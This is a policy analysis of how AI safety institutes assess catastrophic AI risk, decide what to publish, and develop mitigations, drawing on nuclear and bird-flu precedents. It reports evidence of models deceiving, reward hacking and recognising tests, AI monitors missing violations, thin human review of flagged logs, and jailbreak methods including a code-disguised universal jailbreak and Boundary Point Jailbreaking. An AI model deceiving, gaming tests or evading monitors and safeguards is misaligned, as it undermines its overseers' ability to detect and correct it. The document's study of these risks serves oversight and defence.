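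The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission had taken over the work by the time the final report, the *Reactor Safety Study*, came out in October 1975. In its press release, the commission put the yearly chance that someone living near a plant would die in a reactor accident at one in five billion, and described nuclear plants as about 10,000 times less likely to cause fatal accidents than other human activities. Many readers would have known the study only through such comparisons and its separate executive summary.

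Congressman Morris Udall wrote to the commission about his misgivings, particularly over the summary. In July 1977 the commission appointed a review group under Harold Lewis, a professor at the University of California at Santa Barbara. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) considered fault trees and event trees the best tool available where the data were good enough. They also credited the study with working out how accidents of many kinds would unfold.

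The group could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, but concluded that it greatly understated the margins of error. The study often lacked data, used some questionable statistics and could not quantify common-cause failures. On The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, Lewis agreed that the findings might be right, but that there was no way to measure whether they were. The group also found that Rasmussen's staff had ignored or evaded some good criticisms, and that the report was so unclear that outsiders had trouble following its reasoning. It called the executive summary a poor description of the report, and Lewis told the commission that the summary was really a public statement that reactors were safe.

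The electricity industry's research institute, EPRI, largely agreed with the review but defended the numbers. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argued that, at worst, the numbers were too optimistic by a factor of less than four, and that they were most likely quite pessimistic.

The regulator accepted the review group's findings on 18 January 1979. In a policy statement that its chairman sent to Congress (Hendrie, 1979), it withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and said it no longer regarded the estimate of overall risk as reliable. It kept the method and supported its wider use in regulation.

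Ten weeks later, on 28 March, the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A relief valve opened, as it should have, but then stuck open, so the reactor's cooling water drained away. The operators, misled by their instruments, believed the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency supply. About half the core melted, although little radiation escaped.

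Regulators had concentrated on large pipe breaks, but Rasmussen's team had found that small leaks and routine upsets, made worse by human error, contributed more to the risk. Three Mile Island was an accident of that kind. The presidential commission that investigated it concluded from the study's figures that such an accident should have been expected within the 400 or more reactor-years that American plants had run.

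The accident gave less support to the study's main estimate, a one in 20,000 chance of a melted core per reactor per year. At that rate, the chance of a melted core in 400 reactor-years is only 2%. One accident can't establish the true rate, and this reactor came from a different manufacturer than the two the team had studied. Still, the accident is consistent with Lewis's criticism that the margins of error were too narrow. The study was a better guide to how an accident might happen than to how often one would. The regulator relied on the method much more after 1979, and published a new study of five plants in 1990.

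A reader of an AI risk pathway can look for the faults that Lewis's group found. The reader can try to trace a number in the summary back to its evidence, and can search the document for shared causes. A pathway with several barriers and no discussion of how they could fail together is probably too optimistic. The reader can also ask for the critics' comments and the written replies to them. According to the 1975 press release, more than 1,800 pages of comments had been carefully considered.

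### How far AI risk models have come

Murray and colleagues have developed a detailed method and applied it to AI-assisted cyberattacks. They estimate risk by multiplying the number of groups that might attack, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage each success causes. In an invented example, 100 groups make five attempts each, 2% of the attempts succeed and each success costs $3 million, so the damage is $30 million a year. If AI doubles the number of attempts and raises the success rate to 3%, neither change looks dramatic by itself, but together they triple the damage to $90 million.

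The first step is to choose which scenarios to model. In the cyber example, combining types of attacker, target and attack produced 560 scenarios, which the team cut to a manageable set using historical data, plausibility and the ways AI might help. The second step is to estimate the risk without AI. Experts then estimate how each number in that calculation would change if attackers had a model that could solve a particular benchmark task but nothing harder. They estimate alone, discuss their reasons and estimate again, giving a range as well as a best guess. Finally, a Monte Carlo simulation draws many samples from those ranges to produce a spread of possible totals.

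The team tested whether its reviewers were checking the estimates carefully by falsifying three of the twelve probabilities it sent to one cybersecurity expert. The expert objected to all three. One expert is a tiny sample, but any institute could easily repeat the test.

A single risk model can take up to a month of part-time work from people who understand both AI and the relevant field. Murray and colleagues therefore also tried using language models as simulated experts, and the models' estimates closely matched those of one of two human groups. Jackson and colleagues point out that this is circular, because the estimates come from the same kind of system that is being assessed. An institute could reasonably use simulated experts to identify which numbers matter most, and then ask people to estimate those.

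The hardest technical problem, as in the grid example, is that the numbers in a risk model may depend on one another. Most current risk models assume that their numbers are independent. Jackson and colleagues consider this rarely justified, since an AI model that is good at one step of an attack is likely to be good at others. But the number of pairs that might be related grows quickly, from ten pairs for five numbers to 45 pairs for ten.

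One solution is a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of each event depends on the events that point to it. In a network for the grid example, arrows would run from the map to the three barriers that use it. Murray and colleagues use such a network to combine their estimates, but omit many links to keep the work manageable. For instance, their model leaves out the possibility that a higher success rate might attract more attackers. Standard Bayesian networks also can't directly represent a loop, such as attackers and defenders continually adapting to each other.

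Unlike cyberattacks, loss of control has no past rate from which to start an estimate, and the evidence about its individual steps is uneven. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 studies of eight relevant properties on whether each study measured what it claimed to, covered the whole property and would hold outside the laboratory. Overall, they judged loss of control "weakly plausible", which describes the quality and direction of the evidence and is not a probability.

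| Property | Judgement | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic deception | Weakly plausible | Several independent demonstrations, mostly in artificial settings |
| Reward hacking (scoring well without doing the intended task) | Weakly plausible | Two studies agree, but the behaviour was infrequent |
| Autonomous replication | Speculative | Two studies point in opposite directions |
| Situational awareness | Weakly implausible | The most rigorous study found against it |

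None of the 19 studies provided strong evidence that its results would hold in real use. Uuk and colleagues suspect that responsible researchers may never be able to run a realistic enough test of the most dangerous properties, so weak evidence of those properties may reflect limits on research rather than an absence of danger.

Uuk and colleagues' judgement on situational awareness conflicts with the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which found that models now regularly recognise when they are being tested. The disagreement is partly about standards of proof, because Uuk and colleagues wanted studies to separate a model's knowledge of itself from text it had memorised. They also covered only systems available up to mid-2025. Anyone writing a pathway today would be unwise to assume that a model can't tell when it is being tested, particularly after an agent identified AISI by name from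 inside a closed test environment.

The international report is also out of date. Its evidence stops in December 2025, when it judged that AI agents could not sustain the long autonomous operation that loss of control would require. In AISI's November 2026 tests, GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful attack on Zero Energy took more than 15 hours without human help. This doesn't show that a model could escape human control, but a pathway that repeated the older judgement would rely on outdated evidence, so each piece of evidence about capability needs a date beside it.

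Companies' safety frameworks seldom quantify a pathway to catastrophe. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts 12 companies that published or updated a framework in 2025, and finds that these frameworks typically lack explicit numerical limits on risk. Most set limits on what a model can do. American aviation rules, by comparison, require failures that would prevent a safe landing to occur less than once in a billion flight hours.

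Institutes have published research priorities more readily than complete accounts of how a catastrophe could happen. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists risk analysis and the assessment of loss-of-control risk among the work still needed. In its November letter to Andy Burnham, AISI warned that AI could outrun human oversight, but it did not set out the steps by which this could happen or the barriers that might prevent it. No institute appears to have published a complete pathway to a catastrophe with a probability for each step. Some may have written one and kept it private, which can be the right choice if publishing it would help an attacker.

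### Whether the numbers are worth having

Critics of quantified pathways worry about false precision, because a figure such as 0.0013 looks like a measurement even when several of its inputs are guesses. Jackson and colleagues warn that adding detail can make this worse, since the result may vary widely with poorly grounded assumptions. Defenders reply that a model can rank the options correctly even when its overall estimate is wrong.

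The grid example partly supports the defenders. If the share of dangerous orders caused by map errors could be anywhere from 1% to 10%, the yearly risk lies between about 0.0003 and 0.0025. Across that range, halving the map errors cuts the risk by 42% to 49%, while halving the engineer's error rate cuts it by 1% to 8%, so the company should fix the map whatever the true share is. The model is therefore precise enough to guide spending on barriers, but if the law banned any system with a risk above 0.001 a year, it couldn't show whether this one was legal.

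Missing pathways are a more serious problem, because readers can't tell from a calculation which pathways nobody thought of. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American campaign group, complained that reactor risk studies assumed that ageing caused no damage, that pressure vessels could not fail, and that workers made fewer mistakes than plants recorded. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of scenarios favours attacks that were common in the past. They also leave out the usual allowance for unmodelled causes, to keep their first version simple.

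Jackson and colleagues suggest that many such models give a lower bound on the risk. If so, a high total is a reason to act, but a low total gives little reassurance, because any missing pathways would add to it. An institute can include an explicit allowance for unknown causes and list the pathways it considered and dropped. It can also ask a separate team to build its own model from the same end state. If the two models differ, the assumption behind the difference is a good one to research next.

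The lack of an accident record is a bigger problem for AI than it was for reactors. Rasmussen's team could look up how often valves stick, but AI modellers have few comparable figures, and the AI system changes every few months. They also can't check a model of an AI catastrophe against past cases, as insurers check flood models against past floods, and the modelling is meant to help prevent the event that would supply the data.

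Some checking is still possible. A long period without an event puts an upper limit on its rate, which helps with biological attacks. Individual barriers can have a track record even when the whole pathway doesn't, as with the planted orders in the grid drill. Near misses are also accumulating. *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the run-up to the July attack on Hugging Face, and AISI's own incident that month showed that an alert software maintainer can be the barrier that holds. Both incidents happened during tests, so they are weak evidence of how often such incidents would happen in ordinary use, but better evidence of which steps are possible and which barriers people had overestimated.

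The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's instructions to its staff, issued with Hendrie's policy statement, suit this state of knowledge well. Staff could use the study's method to compare accident sequences or alternative designs, but they could use it to estimate the absolute chance that a system would fail only if they had adequate data and could either quantify the uncertainty or support a cautious analysis. They could not make the study's probabilities the main basis for any regulatory decision. The commission also had to enclose the review that criticised the study with every copy it sent out.

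## Deciding what to publish, in what form and when

An institute that finds something alarming has to decide who should know about it. It can publish the whole finding, brief a minister in private, or give different parts to different people. It can later reverse a decision to withhold information but not a decision to release it.

### What publication achieves

Outsiders can check published work. In spring 2026 CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4-Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier. AISI later estimated that V4-Pro and another open-weight model were four to seven months behind in hacking. Because both institutes described their tests, a reader can see that CAISI covered several fields, including mathematics and science, while AISI covered only hacking. A minister who heard just one of these figures in a private briefing would have had little reason to question it. AISI has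 also released testing tools, and AI safety nonprofits around the world have adopted them, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri.

Publication also reaches people who need to prepare but can't receive secret briefings because they have no security clearance, including many whom the institute doesn't know. In *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats*, Kendall and Jarvis (2026) told companies in April that AI models were becoming able to find weaknesses in software and write the code to exploit them, which used to take rare expertise. The two ministers asked businesses to plan for these abilities to improve rapidly over the next year, and cited AISI as the government's source of independent assessments.

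Publishing recommendations also gives developers a shared target. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (AI Security Institute, 2026) describes the practices that AISI considers most urgent and makes clear that it isn't trying to impose them. If AISI had sent its list privately to each developer, none would have known whether its competitors had received the same request, and a company that did the work could reasonably have feared falling behind.

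Publishing a warning also puts its date on record, so people can see later who ignored it. The Joint Committee on Human Rights published its report on AI in September 2026, and the government was due to reply by 14 November. It did not reply, and three days after the deadline a group of human rights and technology organisations complained to the prime minister. They could do this only because the report and its deadline were public.

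### What publication can cost

An information hazard is true information whose spread could help someone cause harm, such as the exact wording that gets a model to ignore its safeguards. Even a verdict published without details can be hazardous, because an attacker can use it to choose a model. The problem is worse with open-weight models because nobody can repair the copies people have already downloaded, whereas a developer can repair a closed model before the institute publishes. Open-weight models also catch up with closed ones within months, so withholding a verdict about hacking mostly gives defenders more time.

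Developers want to protect their training methods and unreleased products, and access agreements usually let them remove such details. But an institute can normally describe what a model can do without revealing them. AISI's report on GPT-6.2 Astra's hacking, for example, gave the success rate and cost of the attacks without explaining how OpenAI trained the model.

If an institute without legal powers publishes a report that embarrasses a developer, it may lose access to the developer's next model. Staff may soften the report to avoid this.

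False alarms also do harm. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2, citing the risk that people would use it to produce fake news and spam. It released the model in November, having seen no strong evidence of misuse. Critics still bring up the episode when a company calls a model dangerous.

An institute can work out roughly how sure it needs to be. Suppose a warning has probability *p* of being right. A correct warning saves *B* by letting people prepare, and a false one costs *C* in wasted effort and lost credibility. Publishing is worthwhile if

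*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *C*, which means *p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*)

If a correct warning does ten times as much good as a false alarm does harm, the institute should publish any warning with more than a 9% chance of being right, even though most such warnings could turn out to be wrong. But each false alarm makes the next one more harmful, because people stop listening. If the harm of a false alarm reached half the good of a correct warning, the threshold would rise to 33%.

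False reassurance can be worse than a false alarm, because it leads people to drop their precautions. Readers may treat a clean test result as a certificate of safety, as many once treated the summary of the 1975 US Reactor Safety Study as proof that reactors were safe. If an institute usually publishes its alarming results, people will also assume that a model it hasn't mentioned passed.

### The dispute over the bird flu papers

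By the end of 2011 the H5N1 bird flu virus had killed more than half of the nearly 600 people known to have caught it. It did not spread easily from person to person, and scientists disagreed about whether it ever could. Two teams with American government funding had altered the virus so that it passed through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for humans in flu research. In August 2011 Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam submitted its results to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison submitted its own to *Nature*.

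The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the American government but cannot give orders, reviewed both papers. In December it recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions and leave out the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The journals were willing to consider this if the government found a way to give the full papers to scientists who needed them.

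The government had no system for sharing the details only with selected readers. The laboratories with the strongest claim to them included those watching for new strains in countries where the virus was circulating, such as Indonesia, Vietnam and Egypt. Nobody had decided who would vet the laboratories or how to stop copies from spreading. American law also made it hard to restrict an unclassified paper to selected readers. In February 2012 the World Health Organization brought together a small group, most of them flu specialists, who concluded that publishing the full papers after a delay would be better than publishing them in part.

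The board looked at revised versions in late March. By then Fouchier had made clearer that the ferrets infected through the air had not died, and the American government had just issued new rules for overseeing such research. The board voted unanimously in favour of publishing Kawaoka's paper in full and 12 to 6 in favour of publishing Fouchier's. Michael Osterholm, one of its members, complained that officials had arranged the meeting to produce this outcome. The Dutch government insisted that Fouchier needed an export licence to send his paper abroad, and granted him one in April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

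Supporters of publication argued that surveillance laboratories could now look for the same changes in wild viruses. Opponents pointed out that the details would be public permanently. No known attack has used the papers, but this doesn't show that publishing them was safe, because very few groups would attempt an attack and one could still happen.

The board sensibly tried to separate the conclusions from the method. The attempt failed largely because nobody had decided who would receive the method, appointed a single decision-maker or set a deadline before the dispute began. The authors, two journals, American agencies and the Dutch government each controlled part of the decision. The attempt also came late, because Fouchier had already described his results at a conference in Malta in September 2011.

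An AI safety institute has some advantages over the flu researchers. It controls its own results and can decide how to divide them before anyone writes a paper. Often only one company needs to know how to get around a model's safeguards, whereas many laboratories had a claim to the flu data. A dangerous open-weight model more closely resembles the flu case, because nobody can withdraw the model and many defenders need to know about it.

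### Splitting a finding into four parts

An institute can divide each finding into a verdict, the evidence for it, the bottleneck (the step that usually defeats attackers) and the method. The bottleneck deserves separate treatment because it is easy to reveal by accident. A researcher who would never publish instructions for an attack might still identify the bottleneck and explain how much the model helps with it, which would show an attacker what to work on.

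| Part | What it contains | Who gets it first | When the public gets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | The conclusion, how sure the institute is, and the conditions it depends on | The developer, for a few days' notice | Within 30 days |
| Evidence | Model version, number of attempts, success rate, budget, safeguards on or off | The developer and partner institutes, with full transcripts | A summary, with the verdict |
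| Bottleneck | The step that now limits the harm, and how far the model helps with it | Cleared officials and the people who maintain the barrier | After someone has strengthened the barrier, if at all |
| Method | Prompts, tools, ways around safeguards, the sequence of steps | The developer; cleared officials if it could help someone build a weapon | After a fix, or never for weapons |

Suppose an institute finds that a closed model can break into water companies' networks once someone has got around its safeguards. The institute tells the public that the model has this ability and that it succeeded in eight of 20 runs on a simulated network. It tells officials and the water companies that the model can defeat a piece of remote-maintenance software that stopped most past attackers. It gives the software's maker details of the flaw, and gives the model's developer the method used to get around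 the safeguards, so that each can fix its own product.

One named person should make these decisions, with advice from a security official and someone who knows the technical field. That person should not also negotiate access with developers, or every publication would become part of a negotiation. Five working days is a reasonable limit for deciding what to do with each part of an assessment. If people are in immediate danger, the institute should warn whoever can stop the harm within hours and do the paperwork later.

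When a deadline passes, the institute should automatically publish the verdict and the summary of the evidence unless the decision-maker signs a reason for delay. It should withhold the bottleneck and the method, because it cannot undo their release, but the decision-maker should have to renew the reason for withholding them every six months. If the institute finds a way around a closed model's safeguards, it could give the company 90 days to fix the problem before publishing it, as security researchers often do with software flaws.

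The institute should keep a record of everything it withholds, listing the date, the general reason, the decision-maker, the recipients and the next review. A parliamentary committee with security clearance can read the full record, and the public can see how many items the institute is withholding and for how long. Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee, which oversees the spy agencies, already does something similar by printing asterisks in its public reports where it has removed sensitive text.

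Someone should read all the parts together before any of them is released, because an attacker might guess the bottleneck from an urgent public notice to water companies even if the institute's own report leaves it out.

The procedure can also become a way to avoid publishing. The signs are verdicts too vague to act on, the same security reason for withholding every item, and extensions that the decision-maker renews without new evidence. If developers start to learn of findings from the newspapers, the institute has probably stopped giving them notice.

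### Trend reports and tests of particular models

Institutes already publish in several forms. The table compares three.

| Publication | What it disclosed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, December 2025 | Trends from two years of tests on more than 30 models. Models completed about half of apprentice-level hacking tasks, up from about a tenth in early 2024 | AISI's estimate of how fast hacking skill was growing became a baseline for later warnings |
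| AISI's evaluations of single models, 2026 | Version, dates, number of runs, cost, and whether safeguards were on | Ministers wrote to businesses in the month AISI published its results for Claude Mythos Preview |
| CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek, September 2025 | With a common trick, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, against 8% for American models | Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick declared that American AI dominates and that relying on foreign AI is dangerous |

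A trend report can show changes that a single test can't. In December 2025, for example, AISI reported that its experts had needed about ten minutes to find a way around one model's safeguards against biological misuse, but more than seven hours for a model released six months later. Some developers had therefore made attacks much harder, though AISI still found weaknesses in the safeguards of every system it tested.

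Such a report goes out of date quickly. By February AISI had a much higher estimate of how fast hacking skill was growing, but it did not publish the new estimate until May. A company that relied on the December report in the meantime would have underestimated the threat. AISI could have avoided much of this by updating the main figures online whenever they changed.

Evaluations of single models come out sooner and are easier to check, but readers may use them to rank products based on small samples. They also lead to dramatic headlines, as the coverage of GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run showed. An institute can reduce the risk of sensational coverage by putting the typical result and the main condition in its own headline.

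Anyone can repeat CAISI's tests of DeepSeek's models, because the models are open-weight. The comparison with American models may be uneven, however, because a closed model's developer can run extra filters around it, while someone who downloads a model gets only the model. The gap between 94% and 8% may therefore partly reflect the difference between a model and a full commercial service, though this difference matters to customers too.

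The larger problem is CAISI's choice of what to publish. It tests American models too, but the fullest results it has published since it was renamed in 2025 concern Chinese models. There are innocent explanations for this. CAISI has been instructed to assess America's adversaries, it needs nobody's permission to test an open-weight model, and its agreements with American developers may restrict what it can reveal. Its annual budget is also small, about an eighth of AISI's, according to ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). But a reader who sees mostly the weaknesses of Chinese models can't tell whether American models did better on the tests that CAISI kept private. CAISI could help by listing every model it has tested, even when it has to withhold the results.

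### The letter of 29 November 2026

De Zoete and Burnikell sent their four-page letter to Andy Burnham on a Sunday. The next afternoon he quoted it to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister, and his office published it at about the same time.

They warned that AI could outrun human oversight, though they were "highly uncertain" about this. They also wrote that AI companies now use AI to build their next models and that there is evidence this is speeding up development. Self (2026), in *Burnham*, quotes their conclusion that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration "may only become available once it is already under way".

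The table gives the letter's main figures as reported in ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), a German blog post that adds its own political commentary.

| Subject | Figures |
|---|---|
| Research at OpenAI | By OpenAI's count, each researcher directs almost six eight-hour days of AI agents' work per working day, up from half a day at the start of the year. Agents complete nearly half of the research tasks that take several hours without human help |
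| Research at Anthropic | By Anthropic's count, AI leads 26% of research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February |
| Pace of improvement | METR estimates from internal data that models are improving about twice as fast as before |
| Monitoring at Anthropic | About 30,000 agents work at once. Automatic monitoring flags about 100,000 logs, and people read about 50 of them |
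| Awareness of tests | GPT-6.2 Astra recognised that it was being tested in 85% of AISI's runs, although the testers had tried to disguise them |
| AI monitoring AI | GPT-6.2 Astra missed 19% of another model's known violations, and 51% when it could also read that model's reasoning |

The letter also covered hacking. Woollacott (2026) reports in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* that the directors cited AISI's shorter February estimate of the doubling time and said the strongest models released since then were improving even faster.

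The companies' figures are hard to interpret. Six days of agents' work may produce much less than six days of a researcher's work, because it is cheap to run many agents at once and discard most of their output. The 26% figure depends on what Anthropic counts as leading a project. METR's estimate is a useful outside check, but it rests on the companies' own data. It is also close to Anthropic's private estimate in August.

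The evidence about oversight is more worrying, because people can easily miss a serious problem if they read one flagged log in 2,000. If 1% of the 100,000 flagged logs contained a real violation, someone who read 50 logs at random would have about a 60% chance of finding none of the 1,000 violations. Anthropic may do better if its software puts the most suspicious logs first, but people then depend on the software to rank the logs correctly.

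GPT-6.2 Astra was a worse monitor when it could read the other model's reasoning, which is surprising because more information should help. The reasoning may have made that model's violations look justified. Developers who plan to have one AI read another's reasoning should test whether this makes the monitor worse. The 85% figure reflects badly on the realism of AISI's own tests, and AISI deserves credit for including it.

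The main judgement compares how fast AI's abilities are growing with how fast people are getting better at controlling them. The figures measure the first fairly directly, but for the second they show only how weak oversight is now, not how fast it is improving. AI might also speed up safety research, so the figures make the directors' warning plausible but don't establish it, which fits the uncertainty the directors expressed.

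Uncertainty of this kind is not a good reason to keep a warning private. If the directors are right that clear evidence will arrive late, waiting for it would use up most of the time to prepare. A false alarm would do relatively little harm if the government responds with preparations that would be useful anyway.

### The response to the letter

Burnham announced a new Cabinet committee on AI, with himself in the chair, and said that AI would be at the top of the agenda when Britain leads the G20 in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office described four principles on which he wants international agreement:

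- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- AI serves good ends such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

Burnham hopes G20 leaders will sign a "Manchester Compact" on this basis in November 2027. He admitted to MPs that the world could not wait that long to act, The Straits Times reported.

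Most of Burnham's immediate measures concerned a cyberattack that had forced the Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline the week before, which he believed AI tools had made possible. He ordered an investigation and a rapid review of every department's defences. He also promised to consider whether the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill should cover government services, and a national cyber plan was due on 9 December. These are reasonable precautions against hackers, but they do little about the letter's main concern, what happens inside AI companies. To address that concern, he asked the companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help. None of the measures his office announced that day gave AISI a right to see the models that companies use internally.

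The directors' warning lost some of its uncertainty as others repeated it. Burnham read MPs the whole sentence, including "highly uncertain". ABC News reported it as something the institute believes "though is not certain", which sounds much more confident. Burnham's written statement said without qualification that the world "is approaching a dangerous tipping point", though he also told MPs that it was not "all doom" and that he did not want to be alarmist. An institute can't control how politicians use its work, but it can state the uncertainty in the same sentence as the conclusion, as de Zoete and Burnikell did, so that anyone who quotes the full sentence also quotes the doubt.

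Supportive commentators treated AISI's authority as part of the news. *De ved mest om AI-sikkerhed i verden* (Fischer-Nielsen, 2026), in the Danish newspaper Jyllands-Posten, said that the letter had raised eyebrows all over the world. The blog ai-monitor praised the letter's sober tone and saw no reason for panic, but thought it had ended the comfortable belief that people have AI development under control. It also concluded that laws that apply only once a product goes on sale come too late if companies use their strongest models privately for months.

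President Trump had rejected Burnham's approach before AISI wrote the letter. In September he posted that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. He was objecting to international rules and didn't address AISI's evidence.

Sceptics of the warning itself can find better support in the AI Security Institute's own *Technical primer*, published on the same day as the letter. The primer says that people still set research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue, that nobody knows how far or how fast the automation of AI research will go, and that progress could slow down as well as speed up. A sceptic could reasonably conclude that writing code and running experiments are the easier parts of research to automate, and that the need for human judgement will slow the automation of the rest. The companies' figures alone can't rule this out.

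### Ministers' consent and a duty to publish

The public saw the letter because Burnham chose to release it. It supported the international plan he was announcing that day, and he might have withheld a letter that criticised his own plans for AI and growth. Peter Kyle also chose to place his 2025 letter about AISI in the libraries of both Houses of Parliament, as he told its recipient he would. AISI regularly publishes research on its website, but it is part of a government department and has no legal right to publish if a minister objects.

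There is a case for requiring a minister's consent to publication. A minister answers to Parliament for what a department publishes, and may know from secret intelligence that a report would expose an investigation. The government may also need time to prepare hospitals or banks before a warning appears. These reasons justify delaying a report briefly or removing a passage, but not keeping an assessment secret indefinitely because it is embarrassing.

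British experience with intelligence reports shows that whoever has the power to clear a report can also control when it is published. The Intelligence and Security Committee sent its report on Russian interference to Prime Minister Boris Johnson on 17 October 2019. Whatever his reasons, he did not clear it until 13 December, the day after a general election, so voters could not read it before they voted. The committee then had to wait for Parliament to appoint new members, and the report came out in July 2020.

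By contrast, the law requires the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee to publish a report on threats to the financial system twice a year, whether or not the government likes the contents. The Bank also publishes some of its advice to ministers on its own website. For example, *The Bank and the PRA's response to HMT, DSIT and DBT* (Breeden and Woods, 2026) replies to a letter from three ministers about AI in financial services. The Bank publicly warned about risks from frontier AI in the week before AISI's letter, and readers had no reason to wonder whether the prime minister had requested the warning.

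Parliament could give AISI a similar duty to publish an assessment of frontier AI twice a year, and a short verdict on each major model within 30 days of finishing its tests. Ministers could withhold a passage for a fixed period on security grounds, but the published version would have to show that something was missing. A committee with security clearance would see the full text.

A duty of this kind would make silence easier to interpret, because a report would be missing only if someone had broken the law or used the power to delay. Developers would know before they shared a model that a verdict would follow. Staff would find it easier to resist pressure to hold a report until after an election or a product launch.

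The duty to publish would not give AISI anything new to report. A developer that disliked the duty could stop sharing its models, unless Parliament also gave AISI a right of access. Reports on a fixed schedule can become bland, especially if every department can edit them. A parliamentary committee could check for this by comparing each edition with the last and asking AISI which judgements it had changed, and why.

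AISI should still be able to give advice privately. If the law required it to publish every letter to the prime minister, its directors would write them with press coverage in mind and give their frankest views by telephone. The duty to publish should therefore apply only to scheduled assessments and test results. De Zoete and Burnikell could still write to Burnham in confidence, but the public would get AISI's view of the same danger in the next assessment, whether or not he released the letter.

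## Developing mitigations and turning them into technical standards

AISI judged in November 2026 that current safety methods have "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times. Institutes can develop some better methods, but AISI and CAISI then have to persuade companies to adopt them.

### Which mitigations suit a public body

Developers should build most of the safeguards inside their own products. Only they can retrain the model, see how customers use it and decide how much usefulness to give up for safety. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, points out that the right mitigation also depends on how people access the model. A filter on a company's own service, for example, does not protect an open-weight model that people run themselves. An institute that designed filters for developers would also be testing its own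 work.

The case for a public body developing mitigations is stronger where companies lack the necessary knowledge, or where one company would have to pay for something that helps everybody.

| Mitigation | Who should lead | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training, filters, banning accounts | Developer | Needs control of the model and sight of its users |
| Monitoring agents inside the company | Developer | Needs constant access to internal systems; the institute can attack the monitors to test them |
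| Searching for ways around safeguards | Developer and institute | A developer has a commercial reason to stop looking too soon |
| Deciding which answers would help someone build a weapon | Institute, with security agencies | Depends partly on secret facts |
| Basic research on keeping AI under control | Institute as funder | Rivals benefit too, so a company will tend to spend too little |
| Shared testing software | Institute | Common tools make results easier to compare |
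| Repairing public computer systems | Cyber agencies, with the institute's advice | The state owns the systems and answers for them |

### Attacking safeguards and reporting the flaws

In September 2025 the AI Security Institute (AISI) published lessons from its work on safeguards with Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic's account from the same week describes what the British and American institutes found in its filters, including a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets past the safeguards for almost any request. It disguised the harmful exchange in a code that the filters didn't recognise. Anthropic changed the structure of its safeguards rather than just blocking that code. OpenAI received more than a dozen reports from AISI about its protections against biological misuse and fixed some of the flaws.

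AISI has since automated part of the search. In February 2026 it described Boundary Point Jailbreaking, a technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The only feedback the attacking software gets from each query is whether the filter flagged it. When the filter always blocks a request, most small changes to the attack make no visible difference, so the software looks for easier requests where one version of the attack gets through and another doesn't. It keeps the better version and moves on to harder requests.

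This search is hard to stop one query at a time, but it triggers many flags, so a developer can catch it by looking for patterns across an account's queries. The research therefore gave developers a specific defence to build, as well as evidence that the filters had failed.

Safeguard testing goes wrong when a developer patches each example it receives but leaves the underlying weakness alone. An institute can detect this by recording how long its experts need to find the next way around the safeguards. In AISI's biological tests in 2025, that time rose from one model to the next. If it doesn't rise, the fixes are probably too narrow.

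### Paying for research and giving away tools

AISI launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million to fund research that tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend. By February 2026 more partners had joined, the total had reached £27 million, and the project had chosen its first 60 grants. These grants average less than £450,000 each, because the fund is also meant to pay for later rounds.

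In April 2025, a second scheme made 20 awards of up to £200,000 each, at most £4 million in total, for research on making society more resilient to AI. Both schemes let AISI use specialists who would not join the civil service.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft are among the Alignment Project's backers, which creates a mild form of the conflict of interest that arises when a developer pays for its own examination. The companies gain from good alignment research whoever does it, but they gain less from a project showing that their favourite method fails, so AISI should choose the grants without them and publish the list of grants. It is too early to judge the first 60 projects. After two or three years, the number of results that developers or testers have put to use will be a better measure of success than the number of papers.

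The free tools have a clearer record. In April 2024 AISI released Inspect, software that sets a model a task, gives it tools, records what it does and scores the result. AISI added a library of dozens of ready-made tests that November. METR later switched to Inspect for measuring the length of tasks AI agents can complete, even though it had built its own testing software to suit its needs.

The Engineering Playbook followed in June 2026. It explains the rest of the system that the AI Security Institute (AISI) spent two years building, with code where AISI can share it. AISI suggests that other organisations use the playbook's five layers as a plan for "building their own AISI". A government starting an institute with a few dozen people could save much of those two years.

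Shared tools can also spread mistakes. If Inspect scored one type of answer wrongly, every organisation that relied on it would make the same error, and their agreement would look like confirmation. Open code helps because outsiders can find the fault. An institute should still occasionally repeat its most important results with different software.

### Strengthening defences outside the model

Two British pilot projects used AI to help find and fix more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities in government systems, and to detect possible attacks. The Cabinet Office announced in October 2026 that the government would extend the programme. This kind of mitigation works whichever model an attacker uses, including an open-weight model that nobody can withdraw.

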